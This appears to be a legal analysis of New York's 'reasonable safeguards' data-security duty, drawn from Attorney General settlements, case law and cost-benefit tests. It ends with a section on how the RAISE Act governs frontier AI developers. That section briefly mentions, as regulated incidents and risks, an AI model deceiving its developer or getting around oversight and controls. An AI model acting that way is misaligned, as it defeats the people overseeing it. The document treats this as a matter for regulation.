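| The company fixed the gap soon after the breach | EyeMed bought a software license with better logging | Inferred |

The office did not explain how much weight each test carries or how many a company has to fail. Its findings on EyeMed's authentication and passwords each combine two tests, because EyeMed used stronger protection elsewhere and the mailbox held so much sensitive data. The finding on logging fits the list less well, because the main objection was that the limited logs hampered the investigation.

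### What the company already knew

The New York Attorney General compared the mailbox with EyeMed's virtual private network to show that EyeMed was "aware of the importance of MFA to reasonable data protections" (MFA is multi-factor authentication). The comparison also suggests, though the office did not say so, that EyeMed could afford the measure and that its staff knew how to operate it.

The comparison with the company's own practice is less convincing for passwords. EyeMed required longer passwords for administrator accounts than for the mailbox, but a company may sensibly demand more of administrators because they can usually change other people's accounts and settings. The Attorney General needed a further reason to expect strong passwords on the mailbox, and found it in the mailbox's contents and its exposure to the web. Used alone, the comparison would also favor a business that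 used multi-factor authentication nowhere over one that used it almost everywhere. To judge the first business, an investigator would have to look at what other companies do.

Warnings are more direct evidence of what a company knew. In October 2026, New York and Connecticut settled with Boston Children's Health Physicians (BCHP) and its network security contractor, XTIUM. Hackers had entered XTIUM's systems in August 2024 and reached the networks of 18 of its clients. They stole BCHP's records on about 825,000 New Yorkers, including the Social Security and driver's license numbers of more than 170,000. *NY and CT get $2.7M settlement from health network BCHP* (Ledda, 2026) reports that a 2023 audit found that BCHP lacked common security policies, standard security tools and an incident response plan. BCHP also had no program for assessing XTIUM and had not clearly defined XTIUM's responsibilities.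 The states concluded that BCHP had not adequately addressed these problems.

BCHP's data security executives had also known for at least two years that an archive of more than a million patient billing records was unencrypted. The archive, which contained Social Security numbers and medical and financial information, remained largely unprotected until the hackers stole it, according to *Pediatric health network, vendor to pay New York $2.1 million* (2026). Attorney General Letitia James said BCHP "knew its data security features were inadequate but did not fix them". The two companies agreed to pay New York $2.1 million and Connecticut $540,000. BCHP will owe the two states another $1.3 million if it violates the agreement.

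The evidence of knowledge is stronger in BCHP's case than in Illuminate's. BCHP's executives knew about the archive that the hackers took, whereas Illuminate's vendor had examined a different system from the one the attackers entered. The vendor's warnings were still useful because the investigators could compare its risk rating and specific recommendations with what Illuminate did. The New York Attorney General put the warnings near the start of the findings, before the description of the attack.

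Not commissioning audits would not make a company safer under § 899-bb, because risk assessment and regular testing are among the statute's own examples of reasonable safeguards. The Attorney General faulted Wegmans for not assessing its cloud databases and Zoetop for not testing its network, so ignorance did not protect either company. EyeMed's promises similarly require it to protect stored passwords in a way that suits the risks that "are known or reasonably should be known".

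### Common measures and the Attorney General's guides

News reports on the BCHP settlement mention no earlier warning to XTIUM. The states faulted the contractor for lacking "common standards for its IT system", as Ledda quotes, and for having no oversight procedures to detect misuse. XTIUM still cannot determine how the hackers got in. Law360's *NY, Conn. Secure $2.7M Deal Over Health Network Data Breach* likewise summarizes the states' claim as a failure to adopt "common" security measures.

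A measure could be "common" because most businesses take it, because most security contractors take it, or because a published standard calls for it. The choice matters, since a precaution that nearly every security contractor takes may be rare among medical practices. An auditor had identified what BCHP was missing, but the accounts contain no comparable list for XTIUM. They also omit the statutes behind the settlement, although the states said that XTIUM had not adopted "reasonable safeguards", which is the SHIELD Act's phrase.

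Other cases rest on more definite standards. Zoetop had broken the payment card industry's rules, and Filters Fast had not installed a patch for a flaw that NIST rated critical. Illuminate's vendor had reported that the company's account management departed from "best practice". The settlement requires Illuminate to follow Amazon's best practices for managing the keys to its cloud system wherever feasible. The company may use an "equivalent, widely adopted industry measure" instead, but wide adoption alone is not enough, because its head of security must also approve the choice and document why the measure is at least as secure.

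The Attorney General has also published two guides that companies can consult before anything goes wrong. One, from January 2022, deals with credential stuffing, in which attackers use automated tools to try usernames and passwords stolen from one service on others. The attacks work because many people reuse their passwords and because an attacker may make millions of attempts, though only a small percentage succeed. *New York Attorney General James Alerts 17 Companies to “Credential Stuffing” Cyberattacks* (Dissent, 2022) reprints the office's account of the research behind the guide. For several months, staff monitored online communities where attackers post tested logins. They collected working logins for more than 1.1 million customer accounts at 17 online retailers, restaurant chains and food delivery services. The office alerted all 17 companies, whose own investigations showed that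 most of the attacks had gone unnoticed. It then worked with them to find out how the attackers had got past their defenses, and nearly all of them added safeguards or planned to.

In the guide, the office recommends safeguards in four areas: defending against attacks, detecting a breach, preventing misuse of customers' information, and responding to an incident. It singles out bot detection, multi-factor authentication and login without a password as highly effective when companies implement them properly. No safeguard works every time, so companies should also monitor their traffic for signs of an attack, such as a spike in failed logins. Companies should make customers confirm their identity again at payment, for example by re-entering a card's security code. The check must cover every payment method, because the office had seen many attackers use a method that did not require it.

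A guide of this kind is a better reference standard than common practice alone. Morrison Foerster notes that the office based it on what it learned from the 17 companies. Their usual practices had let most of the attacks pass unnoticed, so merely describing those practices would have been of little use. The office looked for safeguards that had proved effective. Kelley Drye's *Credential Stuffing* explains that the right safeguards still depend partly on a business's size and complexity, so they are not a uniform checklist.

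The other guide, from April 2023, covers data security more broadly. *The New York Attorney General Issues Guidance on Data Security Best Practices*, by Gesser, Liebermann and colleagues, summarizes the guide's recommendations, which include multi-factor authentication for administrator and remote-access accounts, up-to-date password hashing, encryption, an inventory of where personal information is stored, and closing the accounts of employees who leave. Each corresponds to a failing at EyeMed, Wegmans or Illuminate. The office drew on its own investigations when it wrote the guide, so these matches are unsurprising, and a later settlement's agreement with the guide is not independent evidence that either is right.

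Akin Gump's *New York AG Releases Data Security Guide* (2023) describes the 2023 guide's recommendations as best practices, not legal requirements. Jackson Lewis' *New York AG Releases Guide for Businesses on Effective Data Security* (2023) quotes a sterner warning from the Attorney General's office that businesses must "at a minimum, take the reasonable steps outlined" in the guide. The two descriptions are compatible because a company does not break the law merely by departing from the guide. But the office has announced which steps it considers a reasonable minimum, and its investigators will probably start with those.

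Gesser and colleagues expect the office to be less forgiving of companies that ignore the guide. They point to a $550,000 settlement with Practicefirst, a medical management company, that the office announced after publishing the guide. The alleged failings included poor authentication on administrator accounts, unencrypted files and a lack of security testing.

Treating the guides as a test is nevertheless an inference. The EyeMed and Illuminate findings cite neither guide, and the attacks on both companies began before the office published them. BCHP had more opportunity to learn from the guides, since hackers attacked it about sixteen months after the second one came out. But the news accounts do not report that the states relied on that guide.

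### Sensitive data, combined weaknesses and later repairs

The amount and sensitivity of the data affect how strong a company's protection has to be. EyeMed's mailbox was accessible from the web, which made an intrusion more likely, and its contents made any intrusion more harmful. An account that staff used only to book meeting rooms would presumably have needed weaker protection.

The office tied its finding on EyeMed's old emails to the mailbox's other weaknesses. This is the clearest statement in these settlements that one poor safeguard can make another worse, though the reasoning also fits other cases.

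A recent example is the November 2026 settlement between four states, including New York, and subsidiaries of the Perry Johnson Companies, which transcribe and code medical records. *Medical services company settles with 4 states over 2023 hack* (Smalley, 2026) relays the Attorney General's office's account of the attack. Hackers got in with an employee's login, and the company did not use multi-factor authentication. They then collected passwords and unencrypted patient files. The company's security software recorded their movements but was so poorly configured that it did not alert the security team. The theft exposed the data of more than 13 million people and continued for two months, until the hackers themselves told the company about it. Multi-factor authentication might have kept the hackers out, encryption might have made the files useless to them, and a working alert might have cut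 the theft short.

Repairs made after a breach are the weakest evidence of the six. In EyeMed's case, the Attorney General mentioned them only in footnotes. The Illuminate findings list them under a separate heading, as reported by the company. They include encrypting all student data, disabling inactive access keys and auditing who has access to what. The office did not argue that either company's repairs proved its earlier safeguards unreasonable, and the Illuminate passage reads more like credit than an accusation.

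A quick repair after a breach shows that the measure was available and that the company could carry it out. It is poor evidence that a reasonable company would have acted sooner, because managers learn about their risks from a breach and may buy more protection than they need out of fear. That conclusion is safer for EyeMed's multi-factor authentication, because the company had decided to extend it to email before the attack.

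### The Hand formula and the Sedona Conference's test

Judge Learned Hand (1947) set out the best-known explicit test of reasonable care in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.*, a case about a barge that sank in New York Harbor in January 1944. Two men from a tug had readjusted the lines holding a row of barges to a pier, and soon afterwards the barges broke loose. One of them, the Anna C, drifted against a tanker, whose propeller pierced its hull, and sank with its cargo of flour. The barge's attendant had gone ashore 21 hours before it broke loose. If he had been on board, he could have found the damage and called for help, and two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat. The court had to decide whether the barge's owner had been careless in leaving it unattended.

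Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on three variables: the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the injury if it did (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Someone who leaves out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

or, in words, if the precaution would have cost less than the harm multiplied by its probability.

Hand did not put a number on any of the three factors in his formula. He observed that the harbor was very busy in wartime, that tugs were constantly moving barges in and out, and that someone working in such haste might well be careless. He also accepted that an attendant must be able to go ashore at times. He concluded only that the owner should have had someone aboard during the working hours of daylight, unless the attendant had an excuse. The formula structured his reasoning, but he judged from the circumstances, much as the Attorney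 General does.

The opinion also addresses common practice. Hand left open whether an attendant had to stay on board at night, because the custom of the harbor might not require it and that might settle the matter. But he also cited an 1843 decision that held a schooner liable for damage after its owners left it unattended in Provincetown Harbor, even though this was the custom there. A company that lacks a common safeguard therefore has to explain why, but showing that its competitors were equally careless does not necessarily excuse it.

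The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on a Reasonable Security Test* (2021) adapts the cost-benefit approach to personal data. The Conference is a nonprofit legal research institute. Its working group on data security reviewed a range of laws, including § 899-bb, and found that most left organizations to work out for themselves what was reasonable. The group did not think regulators' guides had solved the problem, because they are not binding and offer no way to determine reasonableness. California's guidance, for instance, set twenty controls as a minimum, which the group considered cumbersome and static.

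Under the group's test, which JD Supra quotes, security is unreasonable if additional or different measures would burden the company and others by less than they would benefit the people making the claim and others. HALOCK, a security firm, gives the test as a formula:

B₂ − B₁ < (P × H)₁ − (P × H)₂

B is again the burden, P is the probability of harm and H is the harm. The number 1 marks the company's existing safeguards and 2 marks the alternative. The left side is therefore the extra burden of the alternative, and the right side is the expected harm it would prevent.

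The Sedona test compares two levels of protection, so it suits a company that already has some security and has to decide whether to add more. Besides the effects on the company itself, the burden includes any harm that the new measure would cause, and the benefits include those to everyone whose data the company holds. Like § 899-bb, the test does not require a breach, and nobody has to prove that the missing measure caused a particular loss. The test uses the outcome that people could reasonably have expected beforehand.

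The Sedona group acknowledged that the wording of some laws may require a different analysis. Section 899-bb could be one of those laws, since it contains no instruction to weigh costs against benefits.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a company holds 2.1 million records, the number that the EyeMed breach exposed. A breach would expose all of them and cause $10 of harm per record, or $21 million in total. The chance of a breach is 2% a year. Multi-factor authentication would cost $50,000 a year and reduce that chance to 0.2%.

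| | Calculation | Amount per year |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm without the measure | 2% × $21 million | $420,000 |
| Expected harm with the measure | 0.2% × $21 million | $42,000 |
| Expected harm avoided | $420,000 − $42,000 | $378,000 |
| Added cost | | $50,000 |

The measure would prevent more than seven times its cost in harm, so it would be unreasonable to do without it. But this result depends heavily on the estimates. At $1 of harm per record, the measure would prevent only $37,800 a year and would not be worth buying. It breaks even at about $1.32 per record. People can also disagree about the cost. If staff time lost to the extra login step raised the yearly cost to $400,000, the measure would fail the test even at $10 per record.

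The same figures help explain the Attorney General's finding on EyeMed's old emails. If the company could delete half of its records, doing so would reduce the expected harm by $210,000 a year without multi-factor authentication, but by only $21,000 with it. Keeping unnecessary data therefore adds ten times as much expected harm when the login is weak.

The EyeMed and Illuminate findings contain no such calculation, and the published accounts of the other settlements do not report one. In EyeMed's case, the Attorney General did not price the better software license, estimate the chance of an intrusion or put a value on the harm to customers. But the six tests provide rough evidence about the same variables. If a company uses a measure elsewhere, if the measure is common, or if the company adopts it soon after a breach, it can probably bear the burden. The more sensitive and plentiful the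 data, the greater the harm. A good warning can be evidence of both probability and harm, as the vendor's "High" rating was at Illuminate.

The burden on the company gets the least attention. No finding against EyeMed or Illuminate takes into account what the missing safeguard would have cost, although some of the companies' promises allow for difficulty. EyeMed, for example, must encrypt private information "where technically feasible". Leaving out cost is a weakness when the dispute is over how much protection is enough. EyeMed's own practice is a good reason to expect multi-factor authentication on the mailbox, but it does not help in choosing between deleting emails after one year and after three. A cost-benefit calculation could help, if the company had decent estimates.

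Such estimates would be very hard to get for frontier AI. There is no record of past catastrophes to calculate a yearly probability from, and a single one could do enormous harm, so small changes in a guessed probability would decide the result. However, an investigator could establish from a developer's records whether the developer ignored its own test results or left out a safeguard that it uses on another model.

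## Whether the settlements amount to a standard that courts would uphold

No New York court appears to have decided what "reasonable safeguards" means in § 899-bb. The six tests come from settlements that the Attorney General's office wrote and the companies signed, so a judge could interpret the statute differently. Courts would probably uphold the duty itself against a company that fell far short of it, but they would have much less reason to defer to any particular finding in the settlements.

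A judgment has authority because both sides have argued the case, a judge has weighed the evidence and given reasons, and a higher court can correct mistakes. An assurance of discontinuance involves none of these steps. Nobody cross-examined the investigators about EyeMed's password rules, and no expert testified for EyeMed that eight-character passwords were normal for a mailbox in 2020. EyeMed might have lost that argument anyway, but the findings don't establish that it would have.

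Companies also have reasons to settle cases that they might win. Because the law does not define a violation, the possible penalty is enormous and hard to predict. A trial costs money and keeps the breach in the news, while a settlement lets the company pay a known sum without admitting anything. Private lawsuits produce few rulings on the standard, since they often settle too. In September 2026, for example, a federal court in New York approved a $10.5 million class settlement with the insurer Lemonade over exposed license numbers (Simpson, 2026, *Lemonade $10.5 Million Settlement Over License Number Data Breach Approved*).

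The settlements also leave out companies whose safeguards held. If most of EyeMed's competitors had a similar gap and were luckier, the findings would look the same. Occasionally, safeguards that held can be compared with ones that failed. In January 2021 the Department of Financial Services (DFS) warned roughly a dozen firms that hackers were probably targeting their car insurance quote websites. Six more insurers then reported attacks, and two of them said the attackers got no private data. *Despite an alert from NYS DFS* (Dissent, 2021) quotes these figures from a later DFS alert, which does not explain what the two had done differently. That explanation would have been better evidence of reasonable protection than another list of failures.

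### Settlements as a form of common law

*The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014), by Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog, makes the best-known case for treating settlements as a source of law. By then, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, had been bringing privacy and data security cases for more than fifteen years under a statute that bans "unfair or deceptive" practices. Nearly all had settled, so there were hardly any court decisions.

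Solove and Hartzog argued that the settlements still worked like common law, the law that judges build up case by case. The FTC published its complaints and orders and raised similar objections from one case to the next. Lawyers studied these documents and told clients which practices to avoid. Over time a vague ban became specific, much as the duty of care did in negligence law. Solove and Hartzog did not claim that the settlements formally bind courts.

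Justin Hurwitz disagreed in *Data Security and the FTC's UnCommon Law* (2016), arguing that the FTC's process lacks what makes common law work, above all courts that decide disputes between opposing parties. An agency that chooses its cases and negotiates the outcomes can be consistent for years without anyone correcting it. Hurwitz is more persuasive on whether settlements are law, but Solove and Hartzog accurately describe how companies use them.

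New York lawyers use the Attorney General's settlements in the same way. A law firm's note in the National Law Review treats a 2025 settlement with Root Insurance as an outline of the measures the office expects of companies holding sensitive data. The terms have become fairly predictable. *Insurance Companies Face $11.3 Million in Fines Due to Cybersecurity Failures* (Copeland, 2024) reports that the car insurers GEICO and Travelers agreed in November 2024 to keep an inventory of private information, use reasonable authentication, log and monitor activity, and improve their response to threats. Eight other car insurers accepted almost the same list eleven months later.

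The payments are much harder to predict. Those eight insurers paid the Attorney General about $17 for each New Yorker affected. *Company that failed to protect medical data agrees to $300,000 penalty* (Ledda, 2026) reports that a company agreed in November 2026 to a $300,000 penalty over a medical data breach, apparently the Perry Johnson case, that exposed files on 4.2 million New Yorkers. The penalty works out to about seven cents for each New Yorker affected.

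The FTC's settlements also go through more checks than New York's. The commissioners vote on each complaint, and the agency invites public comment before it makes an administrative settlement final. It can try a case before its own administrative judge and publish a reasoned opinion. New York's Attorney General has no such tribunal and must go to court if a company refuses to settle. There is therefore less reason to treat the New York settlements as a body of law. They are good evidence of what the office will object to, which may be all a company's lawyer needs, but a judge would have to decide independently whether the objections are right.

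### Fair notice in *Wyndham* and *LabMD*

A company could also argue that the duty is too vague to enforce. Constitutional due process requires a law to give fair notice of what it forbids, and a duty to be "reasonable" leaves companies to guess at much of what they must do. Two federal appeals courts have considered this kind of objection in the FTC's data security cases. Their decisions do not bind New York's courts but are the most useful guide available.

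*FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide Corp.* (2015) arose after hackers broke into the hotel company's systems three times in 2008 and 2009 and stole payment card data on more than 619,000 customers. The FTC called Wyndham's security unfair. Wyndham asked the courts to dismiss the case, arguing that the FTC had never issued rules on what security the law required.

The Third Circuit refused, holding that the ban on unfair practices can cover poor data security and that Wyndham had fair notice. Fair notice required only that the company could reasonably foresee that a court might find its conduct unlawful, not that it know in advance exactly which measures the FTC wanted. Under the statute, whether a practice is unfair depends partly on whether the harm to consumers outweighs the benefits, so companies knew that they had to weigh the likely harm from weak security against the cost of improving it.

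The case was easy because the FTC alleged that Wyndham had no firewalls at critical points and no encryption for some customer files, not just that these protections were weak. The court wrote that after the second attack, it should have been "painfully clear" to Wyndham that its security could fail the test. But the court decided only that the case could go forward, and Wyndham settled a few months later, so no court ruled on whether its security was unreasonable.

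The opinion also bears on Solove and Hartzog's argument. The court agreed with Wyndham that earlier consent orders were of little use for learning what the law required, because the companies had admitted nothing and the orders mostly concerned future conduct. It gave more weight to the FTC's published complaints and its 2007 security guide. By that reasoning, the Attorney General's guides and the findings in a New York assurance, which resemble a complaint, could help give notice of what the law requires, while the promises at the end of the assurance would count for less.

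Section 899-bb's fourteen examples give a company much more guidance on data security than the word "unfair" in the federal statute, but the section lacks the federal statute's cost-benefit test. A challenge to the whole section would probably fail, while a challenge to its use in a particular case would depend on how far the company had fallen short. EyeMed would have had trouble arguing that it did not know a mailbox full of Social Security numbers needed more than a password. It would have had a better case that nobody had told it an eight-character password was too short.

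*LabMD v. FTC* (2018) concerned the remedy. An employee of LabMD, a small cancer-testing laboratory, had installed file-sharing software on a work computer, which exposed a file of personal information on about 9,300 patients. After a long administrative case, the FTC ordered LabMD to set up a comprehensive security program "reasonably designed" to protect such information.

The Eleventh Circuit struck down the order. It assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's carelessness was an unfair practice, so it did not decide whether a general duty of reasonable security is too vague. It objected that the order did not prohibit any specific act and instead required an overhaul to meet "an indeterminable standard of reasonableness". If the FTC later accused LabMD of disobeying, a judge would have to choose between experts who disagreed about what was reasonable, with no guidance from the order.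 LabMD could then be punished for contempt without having known what the order required.

The two decisions are compatible because a legislature can impose an open-ended duty and leave a court to decide afterwards whether a company breached it, but an order backed by punishment has to be more definite. The New York settlements contain both definite and open-ended promises. EyeMed's duty to keep logs for a year would easily satisfy the court in *LabMD*, but the car insurers' promise of "reasonable authentication procedures" might not if a judge imposed it on an unwilling company.

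### Judging safeguards after they have failed

Anyone who reads a settlement already knows that the safeguards failed, and people who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. For *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of unfamiliar events and told some of them the outcome. Those who were told rated that outcome as more likely than other readers did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it.

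Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested how hindsight affects judgments of negligence in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995). Participants considered whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. About three quarters of those who decided in advance thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the cost. A majority of those who were told that the flood had happened judged the city negligent for not taking the precaution. Warning participants about hindsight made no significant difference. An investigator who asks after a breach whether a company should have bought better protection is in much the same position as the second group.

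Judges can sometimes resist hindsight bias. In *Probable Cause, Probability, and Hindsight* (2011), Rachlinski, Chris Guthrie and Andrew Wistrich found that knowing a search had turned up evidence made little difference to judges' rulings on whether the police had good grounds for it. But the law on searches has many detailed precedents that can guide a judge's reasoning, while § 899-bb has almost none.

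The best reply to the hindsight objection is that investigators can rely on evidence from before the breach. Boston Children's Health Physicians' executives knew for two years that their archive was unencrypted, so that knowledge did not come from hindsight. Other companies' decisions at the time are also useful evidence. On 1 February 2021 a vendor warned Alfa Insurance about attacks on quote websites. Alfa noticed unusually heavy traffic on its own site the same day and shut the quoting tool down. Dissent reports that Alfa had to notify only 5,350 people. Alfa also acted without knowing how the attack would end, so its response is fair evidence of what an insurer could do in time.

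This reply does not fully solve the problem, because large companies receive many warnings and the one that mattered is easy to pick out only afterwards. An investigator should look at how the company handled other warnings of the same seriousness. Courts generally do not accept repairs made after a breach as proof of earlier carelessness, partly because companies might otherwise delay making them.

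### *New York v. National General and Allstate*

The Attorney General sued National General, a car insurer, and its parent company Allstate in state court in Manhattan on 10 March 2025. The case could give a court its first real chance to interpret § 899-bb.

When a visitor entered a name and address for a quick quote on National General's website, the site filled in the rest of the form with matching records from a data broker, a feature known as "prefill". It displayed full driver's license numbers, including those of other drivers who seemed to live at the address, without checking who the visitor was. Attackers used automated programs to collect the numbers. Bailey (2025), in *N.Y. AG files complaint in Allstate data breach*, quotes the complaint's claim that National General had "intentionally designed" the site to expose this information.

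The first breach ran from August to November 2020, went unnoticed for more than two months and affected nearly 12,000 people. A second, through a separate quoting tool for insurance agents, affected 187,000 more. Bloomberg Law's *New York Sues Allstate Over Driver's License Number Breaches* (2025) dates the second breach to January 2021, but Insurance Business' *New York AG goes after National General and Allstate* reports that it began in October 2020 and that the company did not detect it until January. If so, the second attack had already begun when National General discovered the first. Checking the agents' tool promptly in November could not have prevented the second attack, but might have ended it about two months earlier.

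The complaint accuses the company of "prioritization of profit over the implementation of reasonable data security safeguards" and of waiting months to notify customers. Maatman, Garippo and Underwood's *New York State (Court) Of Mind* lists the claims as resting on §§ 349, 350, 899-aa and 899-bb of the General Business Law and § 63(12) of the Executive Law. The office is seeking up to $5,000 per violation. If each of the more than 165,000 New Yorkers affected counted as one violation, the maximum would exceed $825 million, so a judgment might settle how to count violations.

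Allstate, which bought National General in 2021, said that it had "resolved this issue years ago" and had promptly secured its systems and notified regulators. The claim of prompt notification contradicts the complaint.

The defendants moved the case to federal court, arguing that it depended on federal law. The complaint alleges violations of three federal statutes, including the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, but makes no claim under any of them. The defendants argued that a company that complies with the federal rules is not liable under the state law, an argument based on the "deemed compliant" provision of § 899-bb. They also argued that the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act overrides the Attorney General's power to bring the state claims.

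On 28 October 2025, Judge Lewis Kaplan sent the case back to state court (*Memorandum Opinion*, 2025). The argument that federal law overrides the state claims was a defense, and a company cannot move a case to federal court because it has a federal defense. The dispute over compliance also did not raise a substantial federal question, because the answer would depend on the facts of this case and "provide little guidance in future cases". Kaplan did not decide whether either defense was valid or whether National General's safeguards were reasonable.

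Kaplan was applying a test for federal jurisdiction, but his remark suggests that a common law of reasonable security would be hard to build. If compliance with the more detailed federal rules depends too much on the facts to guide later cases, compliance with a general duty to be reasonable can hardly depend on them less. Common law can still grow out of such decisions, as negligence law did, but it takes many of them.

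No court appears to have ruled on National General's safeguards as of early December 2026. Consumer Finance Monitor's *New York Court Refuses to Dismiss Attorney General's Sweeping Fraud Case* (2026) reports that a state judge let most of the Attorney General's separate fraud case over the Zelle payment network proceed in July, but that case does not concern reasonable safeguards.

Even a judgment against National General might do little to clarify which safeguards count as reasonable. The court could decide the case on the federal rules or the DFS cybersecurity regulation, without ruling on the general duty. And if the complaint is accurate, showing strangers' license numbers to anyone who typed in a name and address was about as clear a failure as Wyndham's.

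### The eight car insurers and the 2021 alerts

On 14 October 2025, two weeks before Kaplan's ruling, eight car insurers settled over attacks on similar quoting tools. They paid $14.2 million to the Attorney General, who found they had not used reasonable security controls to protect the data of more than 825,000 New Yorkers. They also paid DFS more than $19 million for violating its cybersecurity regulation. The New York Attorney General's *Attorney General James Secures $14.2 Million from Car Insurance Companies* (2025) gives the findings and payments for each company, and Insurance Journal's *8 Auto Insurance Providers to Pay New York $19M Over Data Breaches* (2025) gives the DFS penalties.

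| Company | New Yorkers affected | Main failing | Paid to the Attorney General | Paid to DFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Family and Midvale | About 100,000 each | No full data inventory before changing security systems, and no reasonable testing afterwards | $2.8 million | $2 million |
| Farmers | About 45,000 | Did not find similar weaknesses in other tools after the first attack | $1.3 million | $2.775 million |
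| Hagerty | About 66,000 | Saw unusual activity but did not immediately recognize an attack | $1.3 million | $1.85 million |
| The Hartford | About 30,000 | Had security policies but did not carry them out effectively | $815,000 | $3 million |
| Infinity | About 245,000 | No multi-factor authentication on agents' accounts | $2 million | $2.25 million |
| Liberty Mutual | About 50,000 | No privacy assessment of the tools, and no common security tools | $2 million | $2.7 million |
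| Metromile | About 90,000 | No common tools to prevent or detect attacks | $2 million | $2.05 million |
| State Auto | Over 100,000 | No common tools to spot suspicious patterns of requests | $2 million | $2.5 million |

The Attorney General's announcement does not name the statute behind the findings, but it is probably Section 899-bb. The Department's findings would have made it hard for the insurers to claim that complying with the Department's regulation protected them.

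The closest the settlements come to a general rule is that a company should evidently check its similar systems after one attack. Farmers did not look for the same weakness in its other tools after its first attack, and National General faces a similar accusation. GEICO repaired its public website, but hackers then used its agents' tool, according to Insurance Journal's *New York Fines GEICO $9.75M, Travelers $1.5M Over Auto Insurance Cyber Breaches* (2024). A court would probably agree with this rule, since the *Wyndham* court reasoned in much the same way about repeated attacks.

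Whether the insurers had notice depends largely on dates. DFS first heard of the campaign in late December 2020 and early January 2021. It issued a limited warning in January, then alerted every company it regulates on 16 February. A second letter on 30 March recommended measures such as turning off prefill and using multi-factor authentication, according to Treliant, a consulting firm.

These alerts came too late to warn National General before either attack. The attacks on Midvale, Hagerty and Farmers had also begun before the February alert, though Hagerty said that the alert helped it respond. American Family's incident also began earlier but continued until 19 March, and Infinity's lasted from 7 January to 4 April, so both companies had time to act on the alert. State Auto had the least excuse, because the attack on it began on 11 March, more than three weeks after the alert, and the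 company didn't notice until 31 March.

GEICO and Travelers had also received the January warning. Travelers got several industry alerts before hackers entered its agents' portal in April 2021, but the portal still had no multi-factor authentication. Travelers took more than seven months to discover the breach. Counting payments to both regulators, Travelers paid about $388 for each New Yorker affected and GEICO about $84, compared with about $40 for the eight insurers together. This fits the idea that ignoring a warning increases the penalty, although Travelers' figure is high partly because the breach affected only about 4,000 New Yorkers.

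The alerts gave notice of a danger and, by the end of March, of ways to reduce it, but they did not interpret § 899-bb. The Attorney General's settlements could not have guided the insurers at that point either. The security duty had been in effect for less than five months when the first attack on National General began, and the office did not settle with EyeMed or Wegmans until 2022. A court judging these insurers' conduct would have to rely on the statute, the DFS regulation and alerts, and what the companies knew.

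## What New York law lets the Attorney General judge about AI safeguards

The RAISE Act lets the Attorney General penalize a large frontier developer that conceals, misdescribes or ignores its own safety measures. It does not make weak measures illegal in themselves. The Attorney General would have to challenge weak measures by showing that the developer broke a promise in its own framework, or by using older and more general laws, which fit some AI harms much better than others.

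### What a large frontier developer must do

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the legislature's first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025, on condition that lawmakers would rewrite it. Her approval memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), states that she signed "on the basis of this agreement". She signed the rewritten text on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). This text, chapter 96 of the laws of 2026, repeals the first version and replaces it with a new article.

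The main duty is in § 1421, which the New York State Senate reproduces. A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. The framework has to describe in detail how the company handles ten matters, including:

- the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk
- the mitigations, or protective measures, that it applies in light of its test results
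- its use of outside assessors
- the security of unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that someone would need to steal in order to run the model
- the risks of using its models inside the company, such as a model getting around oversight.

Several other duties require the company to report on what it does.

| Duty | Content | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Update the framework | Publish any material change with a justification | Review at least once a year; publish changes within 30 days |
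| Publish a transparency report on each new or substantially modified model | Summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and other steps taken under the framework | Before or at release |
| Report on internal use | Confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models | Every three months, or on another agreed schedule |
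| Report critical safety incidents | Date, short description and why the incident qualifies | Within 72 hours; within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

The regular reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which must consider passing them to the Attorney General. The urgent 24-hour notice goes to an appropriate authority, such as the police. Most types of critical safety incident involve actual harm, such as a death after someone steals a model's weights. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and does so outside a test designed to provoke the deception.

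Frontier developers of any size may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban does not cover statements that are both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so an executive who sincerely but carelessly announces that a model passed all its tests could still break the law. This reasonableness test applies to the developer's statements, not to the quality of its safeguards.

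Under § 1427, the Attorney General can sue a large frontier developer for four kinds of breach:

1. failing to publish or send a required document that complies with the Act
2. making a false or misleading statement that the Act bans
3. failing to report an incident
4. failing to comply with its own framework.

The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The $1 million maximum is no more than 0.2% of the annual revenue that brings a company into this group. Smaller frontier developers that lie about catastrophic risk also violate § 1421, but § 1427 sets no penalty for them. Individuals cannot sue under the Act.

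### Whether an inadequate framework breaks the law

Suppose a developer's framework says that it uses one short questionnaire to test whether each model can help with biological weapons, and that it filters the model's answers if the score is high. The developer does exactly this and reports the results honestly, but outside experts think the questionnaire is far too easy.

The developer has probably not broken the RAISE Act. The closest provision, § 1421, requires the developer to describe how it handles "reviewing assessments and adequacy of mitigations as part of the decision to deploy". The developer must therefore consider whether its mitigations are adequate and explain how it does so. But the Act does not set a minimum level of effectiveness for them, or forbid the company to release the model if the review goes badly.

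The Attorney General would have two textual arguments on the other side. The first is that the Act defines a framework as protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", so a document that could not mitigate anything arguably does not qualify. This argument would be good against a sham framework with no thresholds or mitigations. It is much weaker against a framework that has both but sets them too low, because accepting it there would turn a definition into a general duty of adequate safety.

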